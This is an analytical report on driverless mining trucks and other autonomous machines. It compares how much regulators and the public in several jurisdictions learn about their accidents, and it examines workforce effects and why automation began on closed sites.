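Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2022) answer the fear of job losses in their presentation slides, *Mining Automation*, by saying that automation needs more people to oversee it. Driverless haul trucks do need more human support than their name suggests, but it is hard to believe that they need more people in total. A mine running 25 trucks around the clock with four crews needs about 100 drivers. With driverless trucks, one controller and one builder per crew makes eight people. The mine would have to add more than 90 technicians, surveyors and other staff to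 make up the difference, and then automation would save little on labour.

Announced job cuts suggest the same thing. AMSJ's *Haul truck runs over light vehicle* reports that BHP planned to automate its Goonyella Riverside coal mine and "sack 340 workers". At four drivers per truck, that is enough workers to drive 85 trucks. The article doesn't specify how many were permanent employees or whether BHP offered them other work, so the number who became unemployed could be much lower.

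A company can also truthfully report no redundancies while employing far fewer drivers, by retraining permanent staff, leaving posts empty when people retire and ending its contracts with labour-hire firms. The transfers at the Chilean mine were a success for 80 workers, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick do not report what happened to the other 120 or more whom the mine interviewed. Judging a claim of no redundancies requires knowing how many people, including contractors, worked at the mine before and after automation.

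In 2026 the industry was still describing the change mainly as one of retraining. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026) describes mines redefining roles and preparing workers for more digital jobs. It calls haul truck drivers perhaps the clearest example of the industry's increasing autonomy, and cites BHP's South Flank mine, where all 41 Komatsu haul trucks are automated. With four crews, those trucks would otherwise need about 164 drivers.

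There appears to be no public count of the drivers who have lost or changed jobs worldwide. The roughly 7,800 driverless trucks running in mid-2026 would need between 23,000 and 31,000 drivers if people drove them, assuming three or four per truck. At 25 trucks per controller, they need about 1,250 controllers. Some of these trucks were new and never displaced anyone, and some Chinese mines automated because they could not find enough drivers. The number of people who lost their jobs is therefore probably well below the number of driving jobs that no longer exist.

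### Workers as witnesses

The public cannot enter a mine, so the people who work there are the main witnesses who can contradict the company's account. In parts of Australia, their representatives also have legal powers over safety. Queensland's coal mining safety law lets the union appoint representatives who can enter a mine, examine its safety documents and order it to suspend operations that pose an unacceptable risk. Jason Hill, who criticised the Goonyella collision, was one of these representatives. Workers at each mine also elect their own. In Western Australia, elected safety representatives can inspect the workplace. Once trained, they can also issue notices requiring an employer to fix a breach and tell workers to stop dangerous work.

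These powers go well beyond an emergency stop button, which halts the trucks but does not oblige the mine to change anything before restarting them. But they are best suited to hazards a representative can see, such as a missing barrier or a badly marked road. A representative trying to find out why a truck moved would need its data logs and probably the supplier's help in reading them.

Contractors and remote staff are harder for safety representatives to cover. Australian safety law generally counts contractors as workers, but a representative's powers usually apply to a particular group of workers, and a supplier's technicians may belong to a different group or have no representative. Labour-hire workers may also keep quiet because the mine can stop asking for them. A representative elected in the pit may have no right to inspect a control room in Perth. Hill told Australia's Mining Monthly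 that people who operate machines remotely, on or off the site, need clear rules for starting them safely.

Most driverless trucks work in China, where the law permits only unions that belong to a federation led by the Communist Party. Chinese miners may well complain to their managers or to local officials, but they have no independent union to take a complaint to the press.

Workers can also publicise an accident without using any formal power. When a haul truck crushed a parked light vehicle at Rio Tinto's Brockman 4 mine, AMSJ illustrated its report with pictures from a Facebook page called Mining Mayhem, presumably taken by somebody with access to the site. The pictures proved the accident had happened, but not whether the truck was driving itself. Rio Tinto said the truck was in manual mode and outside the autonomous zone, and outsiders had no independent way to check.

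Automation leaves fewer of these witnesses. If a mine has two and a half other staffed vehicles for every haul truck, as Hamada and Saito assumed, removing the truck drivers removes 29% of the people driving in the pit. The loss could be larger where haulage employs nearly half the workforce, as it does at a traditional Chinese open-pit mine. Some drivers return as controllers or technicians, but a controller sees the pit mainly through the company's software.

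The remaining workers can still know about a danger long before the public does. One of the 25 interviewees warned that a truck could slide down a wet ramp into a light vehicle if nobody locked the zone in time. In March 2019, the month after the last interview, two driverless trucks collided in heavy rain at Jimblebar. The mine's incident records already showed that wet roads were a problem, so its managers did not need the interview to learn this. People outside the company could not read the interviews until *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* came out in 2020.

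## What do regulators and the public get to see?

If two driverless trucks collide at a mine and nobody is hurt, what the public learns depends mostly on which government oversees the mine. In British Columbia, the government would probably report the collision in a bulletin within weeks, without naming the mine. In the United States, the mine usually wouldn't have to report it. Most accidents with driverless trucks have injured nobody, so a collision like this is a good test of regulatory visibility, meaning how much a regulator and the public can learn about a system's operation and failures, and how soon.

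Six questions make a simple scale, with one point for a yes and half a point for a partial yes.

- Must a regulator accept the driverless system before the operator uses it? A duty to give notice and wait earns half a point.
- Does a public body publish an account of every reported accident? A selection, or accounts with parts withheld, earns half.
- Do the accounts name the operator?
- Can the public find out how many hours or miles the machines ran without drivers?
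- Does the account come out within two months? It earns half if some take longer.
- Can a body separate from both the operator and its regulator investigate? If only the regulator can, that earns half.

The table applies the scale to a collision without injuries.

| Where | Approval before use | Accounts published | Operator named | Driverless hours or miles | Delay | Outside investigator | Score |
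|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in California | Yes | All, some text withheld | Yes | Yes | Weeks | Separate safety board | 5½ |
| Rio Tinto's driverless railway | Yes | Some | Yes | No | Months to years | Separate safety bureau | 3½ |
| British Columbia mines | Yes | All | No | No | Weeks | Regulator | 3½ |
| Western Australia mines | Notice and wait | Some | No | No | Weeks to 17 months | Regulator | 2 |
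| New South Wales mines | None known | Some | Not in weekly summaries | No | About a week | Regulator | 2 |
| Queensland mines | None known | Some | No | No | Up to months | Regulator | 1½ |
| United States mines | No | No | No | No | No account | Regulator, if it finds out | ½ |
| China mines | None known | No | No | No | No account | Possibly the company itself | 0 |

Giving each question the same weight is a simplification, but British Columbia would rank first or tied for first among the mining jurisdictions under any weighting, because it does at least as well as the others in every column. No mining regulator in the table publishes how long the trucks ran without drivers, so nobody outside the companies can turn incident counts into rates. The ranking would be different for fatal accidents, because American mines are among the most closely documented after a death.

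### Western Australia's two codes

Western Australia had driverless trucks for seven years before it had a code of practice for them. Mining Weekly's *WA introduces world's first code of practice for autonomous mining* reported in September 2015 that the code had taken 18 months to write. Mining companies and equipment manufacturers, which had most of the expertise, served on the working group with the regulator, so companies helped write the standard that inspectors would apply to them.

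Under the code, a company had to submit a project management plan before it introduced driverless machines, or an addendum if the mine was already operating. The plan had to describe what the system could and could not do, how it would fail safely, where staffed vehicles would meet driverless ones, and how the mine would investigate failures.

Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum also listed the failures that a mine had to report even if nobody was hurt, such as a truck leaving its designated area because of a malfunction, starting without an "all clear" or failing to stop when told to. A truck that failed to start was not reportable. This list is probably the most useful part of the code for anyone studying the technology, because these failures can show a problem long before someone is injured.

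The code excludes remote operations centres, although Rio Tinto supervises machines in the north of the state from Perth. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum also wrote the code's aims around the Mines Safety and Inspection Act 1994, which the state replaced in March 2022 with general work safety legislation and new mining regulations. The regulator's website still carried the original wording of those aims in a version updated in February 2025. The code ties the reporting duties to sections 78 and 79 of the old Act, so a mine manager has to work out which current duties correspond to them.

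A mine now has to submit a notification of high-risk mining activity. WA Government's *Compliance forms for mining and exploration* includes a category for introducing or substantially changing "externally-controlled" mobile plant, which very likely covers driverless trucks, although no category names them. Under the general procedure in WA Government's *Notification of high risk mining activity*, the mine may not begin the activity until the regulator has acknowledged the notice and a waiting period has passed, and it must then carry out the activity as the notice describes. The waiting period is 30 days for high-voltage equipment and may differ for driverless trucks.

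An acknowledgement is weaker than an approval. It confirms that the regulator has received the notice. An inspector who reads the notice may object, but the mine does not have to wait for anyone to decide that the system is safe. The 2015 code, by contrast, referred to the plan's "approval requirements". The practical difference depends on how thoroughly inspectors review the notices, which the public cannot see.

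The state's new traffic code, which the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety published in August 2026 as *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, covers driverless machines in less than two of its 109 pages. It requires companies to use the high-risk notification to show that they can manage the change. It also adds water carts and road trains to the 2015 code's list of machines, and refers readers to that code for further details. The 2015 code therefore remains the state's main guidance on driverless mining, despite its legal references.

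The new pages do reflect some of the accidents. They list overwatered roads, emergency braking and loss of control among the risks for mines to consider, the sequence that put a truck into a roadside ridge in July 2017. They also list the recovery of stopped trucks, the task two workers were doing when the trucks they were boarding drove off. The code came out more than seven years after two driverless trucks collided in heavy rain at Jimblebar. It generally recommends that mines have procedures for heavy rain, such as lowering speeds or stopping traffic.

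Most of this is advice. The department uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for recommendations, and a mine may use another method that is at least as safe. But a court can treat the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard, and an inspector can cite it when ordering improvements. A mine must, however, consider collision avoidance equipment or explain why it did not.

### What happened to Western Australia's incident records?

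Haight and Burgess-Limerick's count of incidents in Western Australia's database stops in May 2021, and extending it to later years would be difficult. The regulator now issues monthly summaries, though it is unclear whether they formally replaced the database. WorkSafe Mines Safety's *Incident Summary June 2026 edition* (2026) came out on 21 July, three to seven weeks after the incidents it covers. It featured a collapsed gearbox, an excavator that tipped over the edge of a stockpile and a broken wheel-loader fork. The descriptions do not name the operators.

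Such summaries are good for warning other mines but a poor basis for counting accidents. If the editors choose cases for the lesson they teach, a year in which no driverless truck appears could mean that none had an accident or that other accidents were more instructive.

In June 2026, members of the Mining and Petroleum Advisory Committee, which advises the state's minister, noted that the official statistics usually lagged, with 2024/2025 given as the period. They also noted that the statistics did not always explain notable changes or identify emerging issues (*Communique*, 2026). The regulator is working towards an interactive dashboard. The rules on which incidents companies must report may also change, since submissions to a review of the work safety Act raised them.

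More detailed reports can take much longer. The boarding near miss happened in December 2019, and WorkSafe WA approved the public report on it about 17 months later, on 24 May 2021. The regulator may have warned other mines privately in the meantime, but a mine that relied on public reports had no official account of a danger its own workers might have faced.

The report does not name the mine or give the date of the near miss, so readers cannot tell from it how long publication took. Missing dates can mislead even specialists. In April 2025 the New South Wales regulator reprinted Western Australia's account of a driverless truck hitting a water cart, in a list of publications of interest to the industry. The entry does not give the date of the collision, which happened in August 2014, more than ten years earlier. Someone compiling accidents from such bulletins could easily record it as new.

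### British Columbia's plan and its bulletins

British Columbia requires more, including an autonomous mining plan before driverless trucks start work. The Government of British Columbia's *Historical Health, Safety and Reclamation Codes* dates the plan requirement to 2022, about four years after driverless trucks began work at the province's Highland Valley copper mine. In 2024 the province extended the requirement to other new equipment, including battery and hydrogen vehicles.

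A qualified professional has to prepare the plan. The Government of British Columbia's *Emerging Technology Implementation* (2024) lists its required contents, including a detailed risk assessment, the system's limitations and backups, a commissioning plan, training, emergency arrangements and a process for investigating failures. For driverless machines, the plan must also cover how the mine will manage their interactions with people and staffed vehicles. The mine has to compare the project with the province's mining code and explain how and when it will close any gaps.

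The mine's health and safety committee must have a chance to comment before the plan goes to the chief inspector of mines. The committee cannot veto the plan, but the province expects the mine to bring committee members to the review meetings. A ministry project manager runs the review with a committee of specialists, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Are your mining operations automated?*. The mine may use the system only after the chief inspector confirms that the plan meets the code and suits the site, and the mine must then follow the plan. An accredited organisation must also certify that the equipment meets a recognised standard.

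This is a real approval, and it gives workers a say before the company is fully committed. But the regulator still depends partly on the manufacturer, because the province does not expect companies to disclose proprietary details of the technology. The chief inspector may therefore know what a truck is supposed to do without knowing how its software controls it. This is a modest problem for a truck that follows fixed rules, since inspectors can test it against its description, but it would be more serious for a system whose behaviour came from machine learning.

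The province's rules are also weak on growth. A mine must update its plan and obtain a new confirmation before any material change, such as switching suppliers, adding driverless drills to driverless trucks, or bringing staffed vehicles into an area that had been separate. Adding more trucks may not require an update if the original plan already dealt with the hazards. A change like the growing dozer fleet at Wilpinjong would require an update only if somebody recognised that supervising more machines was a new hazard.

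Once the trucks are running, the public depends on the weekly bulletins, which are unusually complete. They describe every reportable incident they count and usually label those that involve autonomous equipment. In the week to 1 March 2026, one description referred to "an empty haul truck", and only the label showed that the truck was driving itself.

But the Government of British Columbia does not name the mines, operators or manufacturers. The chief inspector knows which mine reported each incident, so the province has chosen to leave the names out. A reasonable argument for this choice is that a mine manager may describe an embarrassing near miss more candidly if journalists can't connect it to the company. The missing names mainly affect the public and most researchers. Few mines in the province have driverless trucks, so people in the industry can probably guess which one reported an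 incident.

### New South Wales and Queensland

New South Wales publishes mine incident summaries quickly but selectively. NSW Resources Regulator's *Weekly incident summary* (2025) for the week ending 4 April came out on 11 April and covered three of the 45 incidents that mines had reported. The entries give the type of mine, such as an open-cut coal mine, but not its name. The regulator adds advice to each entry and refers readers to its annual reports for fuller statistics.

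The regulator may well choose to publish a driverless collision case because such collisions are unusual. That probably becomes less likely as the trucks become ordinary, so the number of published driverless accidents could stay flat while the real number rises.

The state's regulator can be thorough when it decides to investigate. After the Wilpinjong collision, which hurt nobody, it published two accounts within the same year, one reconstructing the accident in detail. Mine operators and researchers cannot know in advance which accidents it will report on this fully.

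In Queensland, a trade magazine, not the inspectorate, publicly identified the mine where the excavator collision happened. Both states appear to rely on a mine's general duty to manage risks, supported by guidance, rather than on a separate approval for driverless trucks. Their inspectors can order a mine to stop work, but they usually become involved after the company has made its main decisions.

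### Why do American records contain no driverless machines?

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no automated mining machines in the American records they searched from 2010 to 2020. This could be because the country had few driverless machines, because the machines hurt few people, or because the records had no place to report what went wrong. All three probably contributed, but the small number of machines is enough to explain the result.

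Haight (2024), in *Global Perspectives on Mine Automation*, told a federal research meeting that American mining was behind other advanced countries in automation. The Bagdad copper mine in Arizona began converting its trucks to driverless operation only in 2023. If ten driverless American trucks had each worked 6,000 hours a year for two full years before the end of 2020, they would have worked 120,000 hours in total. At Jimblebar's rate of about six injuries per million hours of driverless haulage, one would expect about 0.7 injuries in that time. The chance of no injuries at all would be about 49%, so their absence is almost no evidence of whether the trucks were safe.

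Under American rules, mines would also not have had to report most of the accidents known from Australia. They must report deaths, injuries that need more than first aid, and specific listed events such as explosions, roof falls and serious fires. The list does not include a driverless truck sliding into the oncoming lane or a collision between two unoccupied vehicles. Western Australia's 2015 code made such a collision reportable.

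The injury report form has fields for the type and manufacturer of the equipment involved, but not for whether it was driving itself. A researcher has to look for that in the written description, where the mine may have put only "haul truck", as British Columbia did in one of its labelled entries. So the search could have missed an injury caused by a driverless truck.

In other respects the United States publishes more than Australia or Canada. *Mining Industry Accident, Injuries, Employment, and Production Data*, from the federal regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), provides injury and worktime reports up to the first quarter of 2026. MSHA's public data files identify the mine and operator for each reported injury and give the hours people worked at each mine. Driverless haulage reduces those hours. A mine could replace its drivers, have as many slides as before,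 and show fewer hours and fewer injuries, with no sign of the slides in the federal record.

American death investigations are also detailed. The New South Wales regulator's April 2025 bulletin reprinted findings on three deaths in American mines between August and November 2024. For each death, the findings gave the date and time, the sequence of events and what the mine operator had failed to do. If a driverless truck killed someone in Nevada, the public would probably learn more, and sooner, than the public in Western Australia did about the boarding near miss.

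Federal rules do not require mines to get approval for driverless haul trucks used at the surface. A rule that took effect in January 2024 requires mines to have a written safety programme for surface vehicles and other mobile equipment. The programme must identify hazards, cover maintenance and training, and consider new technology that could improve safety. MSHA can inspect the programme but does not approve it in advance.

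Federal approval of electrical equipment mainly concerns permissibility, which means that the equipment will not ignite gas in an underground coal mine. *Mining and Machinery Struck-by Injuries*, from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), warns that a permissible machine can still be unsafe when a computer controls it. It says the question of how to develop, evaluate and maintain safe computer control is unanswered. NIOSH researches hazards but does not regulate mines.

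NIOSH's research capacity has been unstable. In *Welcome*, Luxbacher listed new NIOSH contracts, including one for an autonomous underground shuttle car and one for a university project on automated monitoring, planned to run from September 2024 to 2029. In April 2025 the government sent layoff notices to most of NIOSH's staff, including mining researchers, then withdrew many of the notices in January 2026. Even a temporary loss of staff is badly timed, because American mines are beginning to install the machines that were missing from the earlier records.

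### China

In China, the public may never learn of an accident that injures no one. Chinese law requires the authorities to publish investigation reports on work accidents, and these reports usually name the company. A death caused by a driverless truck should therefore become public eventually, although a local official or a company may try to conceal it.

Near misses and damaged trucks can get less outside scrutiny. A county government may let the company investigate a minor accident itself if nobody is hurt. No routine series of incident summaries comparable to British Columbia's appears to exist for Chinese mines. Mines may tell regulators a good deal in private, so China's zero on the scale does not mean that its regulators know nothing. But anyone else trying to learn from the world's largest driverless fleet has to rely mainly on suppliers and mine owners.

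### What robotaxi companies have to disclose

On American public roads, companies report crashes under a standing order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued in 2021 and whose third version took effect in June 2025. If a company's automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash, the company must report the crash within five days if somebody died or went to hospital, the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag went off. It reports less serious crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

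NHTSA publishes the reports as a data file with the company, vehicle, date and location. This is far more than any mining regulator provides for a collision in which nobody was hurt. The 2025 version loosened the rules. Under earlier versions, companies had to report serious crashes within one day, and there was no $1,000 threshold. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the written description as confidential business information. Tesla did this for its robotaxi crashes in 2025, so readers could see that a crash had happened but not how.

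The order applies to publicly accessible roads. It covers a driverless truck that hits a parked car on a street in Phoenix, but not one that has the same kind of collision inside a mine, even if it is just as dangerous.

The federal order does not require companies to publish their mileage, so its data alone cannot be used to calculate crash rates. California collects much of the missing data. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before it tests or deploys driverless cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission before it charges passengers. The state's testing rules have long required a report within ten days of any collision that causes damage or injury, and the department posts these reports under the company's name. Companies testing driverless cars have also had to report their mileage each year, and the commission collects trip and mileage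 data from passenger services. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

Together these rules let outsiders calculate a named company's crashes per mile in a particular city and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers. Much about the comparison is still open to dispute, such as which human crashes go unreported to the police, but independent researchers can work from public data. By contrast, nearly every comparison of driverless and driven haul trucks starts with numbers that a mining company chose to release.

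Mandatory reports can be false. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

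The company's report was inadequate, but several agencies were each entitled to the evidence, and one noticed that the accounts did not match. A mine usually reports to a single safety regulator, so if it leaves something out, an inspector has to discover the omission from the mine's own records or from a worker.

### A driverless railway under a different regulator

Rio Tinto also runs driverless trains between its iron ore mines and its ports in Western Australia. They began regular work in 2018 on a private network of about 1,700 kilometres, with controllers in Perth. The trains carry the same ore as Rio Tinto's driverless trucks, but the railway comes under a different safety law.

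Western Australia's 2015 mining code excludes machines that run on rails. However, its appendix lists ore trains, during loading and unloading, among the uses of automation, as does the 2026 code, so the boundary between mining and rail oversight is a little unclear at those points. Between the mine and the port, the company answers to the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator. It needed the regulator's approval to run trains without drivers and received it in May 2018.

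The Australian Transport Safety Bureau can investigate rail accidents independently of the company and the regulator. It looks for causes without assigning blame, and the law requires it to publish a report when it finishes an investigation. It has no such role in haul truck collisions at mines.

In February 2024 one of Rio Tinto's loaded driverless trains derailed without injuring anyone. The company confirmed it publicly, and news reports named the operator and the line within days. The derailment became public partly because a blocked railway delays exports, and investors want to know why. The press also named Fortescue after its collision at Christmas Creek. But after the derailment, federal investigators had the power to examine the wreckage, so Rio Tinto could not control who did.

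An investigation by the bureau can reveal much more than a mining regulator's anonymous page. In November 2018 a BHP ore train in the same region ran away for about 90 kilometres after its driver had climbed down to inspect it, and controllers deliberately derailed it. The bureau named the company, released preliminary findings about four months later and published a full report in 2022. The full report took more than three years, compared with 17 months for the boarding near miss, but the wait was less harmful because other railways could act on the preliminary findings.

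The bureau chooses which accidents to investigate, so a derailment may not lead to a full report. Neither the regulator nor the bureau publishes how many kilometres Rio Tinto's trains run without drivers. The railway therefore scores two points below California's robotaxis, but one and a half points above the driverless trucks at the mines where its trains load. The company controls both the railway and the mines, and the public has little more reason to be on a remote railway than in a pit. Regulators and the public can see more of the railway's operations because of rail safety law, which Parliament could in principle copy for mines while keeping them closed to the public.

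## Did autonomous machines reach private sites before public places, and why?

The Port Island Line in Kobe, Japan, began carrying the public without drivers in 1981, 37 years before Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains. But the Muskingum Electric Railroad, a private industrial line in Ohio, ran coal trains without crews from the late 1960s. Whether driverless trains started in private therefore depends on which trains are counted and how far back the comparison goes.

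Of eight well-known kinds of autonomous machines, five started on closed sites, including mine trucks. The other three (delivery robots, drones and robotaxis) started in public or had no clear private beginning. Robotaxis and delivery robots rely heavily on machine learning, so they are closer precedents for highly autonomous AI than haul trucks that follow fixed rules.

### When each machine started work

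A fair comparison needs the date each machine began commercial work with nobody at the controls, even if people still monitored it remotely. Most of these dates come from the companies' own announcements.

In 1993 a container terminal in Rotterdam began using driverless vehicles to carry containers between the quay and the storage stacks. The vehicles navigated by markers buried in the ground, inside an area closed to people. The International Transport Forum counted about 50 automated terminals in 2021, with roughly 4% of the world's container capacity. The nearest public equivalent, driverless heavy trucks, began commercial work on American public roads only in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026).

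Warehouse robots followed around 2006, when the American company Kiva Systems began installing squat machines that lift shelves and carry them to human packers. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 and announced its millionth robot in 2025. Robots that clean floors or scan shelves in shops became common about a decade after Kiva's first installations. Since 2001, the Japanese manufacturer FANUC has run factories where robots build other robots for weeks without staff, and public places have no equivalent.

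Google's data centres are the most relevant private case because their cooling system used machine learning. In 2016 the system only made recommendations to the operators, but by 2018 it controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how much energy different settings would use, and chose the settings with the lowest predicted use within safety limits. A separate local controller checked the choice before applying it, and the operators could take over at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. Other companies began selling machine-learning cooling controls for shops and offices about a year later.

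Delivery robots went almost straight to public places. Starship Technologies began a commercial service on the pavements of the English town of Milton Keynes in 2018. In China, larger delivery vans gained an early right to use the roads when a Beijing demonstration zone issued rules for them in May 2021. The manufacturer Neolix was among the first to receive vehicle codes, according to the Beijing Municipal Government (2021). Some earlier vans worked in business parks and on university campuses, but these are not closed sites, because students and visitors walk through them freely. China had 47,000 driverless delivery vehicles in the first quarter of 2026, up from around 10,000 in 2024, according to transport association figures on the website of BCCCI.

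For drones, the dates for public places and private sites are close together. Zipline began flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016, over land where anyone might be standing. About five months later, the Israeli company Airobotics received permission to fly drones over industrial sites without a pilot.

Robotaxis had no clear early phase on private sites. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. By October 2026, the United States and China had about 12,000 robotaxis, according to DIGITIMES's *美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長 2026年產值成長100% 合計估達8.5億美元* (2026).

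| Machine | Closed site | Public place | Scale | Source for scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine haul trucks | 2008 | 2025, heavy trucks on highways | About 7,800 running, mid-2026 | CCTV and GlobalData |
| Container-terminal vehicles | 1993 | 2025, heavy trucks on highways | About 50 terminals, 2021 | International Transport Forum |
| Warehouse robots | About 2006 | About 2017, in shops | Over 1 million at Amazon, 2025 | Amazon |
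| Factories without staff | 2001 | No public version | No reliable count | None |
| Learned control of cooling | 2018 | About 2019, in shops and offices | No reliable count | None |
| Delivery robots and vans | No clear start | 2018 | 47,000 in China, early 2026 | BCCCI |
| Delivery and inspection drones | 2017 | 2016 | Over 1 million deliveries by one company, 2024 | Zipline |
| Robotaxis | No clear start | 2020 | About 12,000, October 2026 | DIGITIMES |

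### Robotaxis have overtaken mine trucks

In 2009, a year after the first driverless mine fleets, Google started the project that became Waymo. It took eleven years to open a driverless service to the public. Mine trucks had a long head start, but robotaxis appear to have caught up around the end of 2024.

| Date | Robotaxis | Driverless mine trucks running |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Fewer than 4,000 | About 3,600 |
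| End of 2025 | 6,500–8,000 | 5,800–6,400 |
| 2026 | About 12,000 (October) | About 7,800 (mid-year) |

The higher robotaxi figure for 2025 comes from the IEA and the lower one from the research firm Berg Insight, as reported by Malinga (2026) in *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*. The mine figures combine Chinese industry totals with GlobalData's count for other countries. Between the end of 2024 and 2026, the robotaxi fleet grew by at least 80% a year and the mine fleet by about 67%. Both rates are approximate because different organisations counted the fleets at each date, but robotaxis are growing at least as fast as mine trucks and from a slightly larger base.

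The companies expect to grow even faster. Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. It also reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Waymo would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks to reach that 2026 target, so it will probably miss it. The Chinese company Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026).

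Counts of cities vary more than counts of vehicles. The IEA puts commercial driverless taxis in more than 20 cities worldwide. Baidu says its Apollo Go service alone has reached 30, but that includes places such as London where it is only testing, as 杨 (2026) describes in *百度Q3财报*. DIGITIMES counts six Chinese cities with robotaxis. WeRide, another Chinese company, has more than 1,800 vehicles in 60 cities, according to Huxiu's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026), though this may include vehicles other than taxis. Even Waymo's total depends on how cities are defined. It opened its 14th city in September, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, but had 13 metropolitan areas by another count.

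These cars are also highly autonomous. In California, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles between July and September 2026 and stopped for remote help 161,824 times, according to state data that Hubbard (2026) analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is one request every 206 miles, or nearly 14 hours of driving at an average of 15 miles an hour.

Nordqvist's prediction that mines would come first was about the share of daily work that driverless vehicles do, and mines are still ahead on that measure despite the robotaxi figures. Driverless trucks make up at least 6% of China's mine trucks and about 90% of Rio Tinto's in Western Australia. The IEA expects between 700,000 and 3 million robotaxis in 2035, which would still be a small fraction of the world's taxis and ride-hailing cars. In San Francisco, though, Waymo overtook Lyft in 2025 to become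 the second most-used ride-hailing service.

Chinese delivery vans are stronger evidence against the idea that driverless vehicles belong mainly on private land. They outnumber driverless mine trucks by about six to one, and over 100 Chinese cities allow them on public roads. They are small and slow, so they can do much less damage than a robotaxi or a haul truck. KrASIA's *China races ahead in robovans even as autonomous delivery challenges remain* describes some that also work off the road, with Neolix vans carrying parcels inside a Shenzhen metro station at little more than walking pace.

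### Changing the site to suit the machine

The best explanation for why autonomous machines started on private sites is that an owner can rebuild a site around the machine. The Rotterdam terminal buried markers in its pavement, Kiva put coded stickers on warehouse floors, and the Bagdad copper mine widened its roads. A robotaxi company can map the streets in detail and choose where to operate, but it cannot ban cyclists or move a junction.

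Driverless passenger railways show that control over the route matters more than seclusion. A metro operator fences its track, installs signals and puts doors on the platforms, so a simple machine can work safely even though thousands of people use it every day. The driverless pods at Heathrow airport, which have carried passengers since 2011, also run on their own track. Kobe and Lille had driverless trains in the early 1980s, while most ore railways still have drivers despite being more secluded.

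This explanation also fits the order of events. The earliest machines on the list follow markers or fixed routes through sites that the owners have heavily modified. Robotaxis came later because they needed sensors and machine learning good enough to handle unmodified streets. As machines improve, owners need to modify the surroundings less, so closed sites should lose some of their advantage. This could matter a lot for AI, because a system that handles unfamiliar situations well has less need for a specially prepared workplace.

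Control over a site doesn't guarantee success, however, as the failed attempts at underground automation show.

### Who pays, and who is nearby

On a closed site, the company that pays for the changes usually gets the benefit. A mine that spends millions on roads and a radio network keeps the savings from its driverless trucks. On a public street, the city owns the road, the taxi company collects the fares, and pedestrians bear some of the risk but get none of the money. A taxi company would gain from better lane markings, but it can't easily charge its competitors for using them.

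Companies have avoided part of this problem on public roads. Waymo owns its cars and develops their software. In China, large courier companies invest in delivery van manufacturers and buy many of their vans, according to The Wire China. ZTO Express went from just over 350 vans in late 2024 to more than 2,000. Mine owners in China, by contrast, often split the costs and savings with suppliers such as EACON. Expensive changes to a site are easier when the same party pays and benefits, but the table suggests that this arrangement is neither necessary nor unique to private land.

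Training is a less convincing explanation, since it has probably helped less than keeping people out. Mines train everyone who enters the autonomous zone, but trained drivers still cut in front of trucks. Most of the other early machines worked away from people. The Rotterdam vehicles and the Kiva robots operated in areas that people normally did not enter, and a cooling system has no bystanders to train. Robotaxis and delivery robots work among people who have had no training.

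### Expensive labour explains automation better than location

Automation saves mines the wages of several drivers per truck, but it saves wages on taxis and delivery vans too. The driver accounts for more than half the cost of an ordinary taxi service, according to the IEA. In *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets* (Browning, 2026), Neolix executive Will Zhao named driver shortages as a main source of demand for the company's vans and said, "This is a labour story before it’s a technology story." Zhao had an interest in selling vans, but a manager at the courier company Yunda also said that driverless vans could cut operating costs by nearly half, in *Driverless delivery cars transform courier sector* (China Daily, 2026).

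Wages therefore help explain which jobs companies automate, but they do little to explain why some machines start on private sites. Cheap equipment can also make automation worthwhile where wages are low. DIGITIMES values robotaxi services at $700 million a year in the United States and $150 million in China, or about $117,000 and $22,000 per car. China nonetheless has slightly more robotaxis, perhaps because they cost less to build. The IEA reports that one of Baidu's cars costs under $30,000, while Waymo's cost around $70,000.

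The same is true of delivery vans. The courier company SF Holding used 80 of them in Shenzhen to do work that would have needed 35 people and 35 ordinary vehicles, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *City builds China’s first urban unmanned delivery network*. Using more than two vans to replace each worker and ordinary vehicle makes sense only if the vans are cheap. The Wire China reports that a van cost over 1 million yuan a few years ago and that some now sell for under 20,000. Manufacturers may charge separately for the driving software, so the total cost has probably fallen less than those prices suggest.

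### How much does road law matter?

A mine needs no road permit for a truck that never leaves its land, although it may have to satisfy a mine safety regulator. A robotaxi company usually needs permission in each city or state, and the IEA lists city-by-city testing and approval among the things slowing growth. Waymo, for example, could not expand its paid service to an area covering 18 counties until California's Public Utilities Commission approved the expansion in August 2026.

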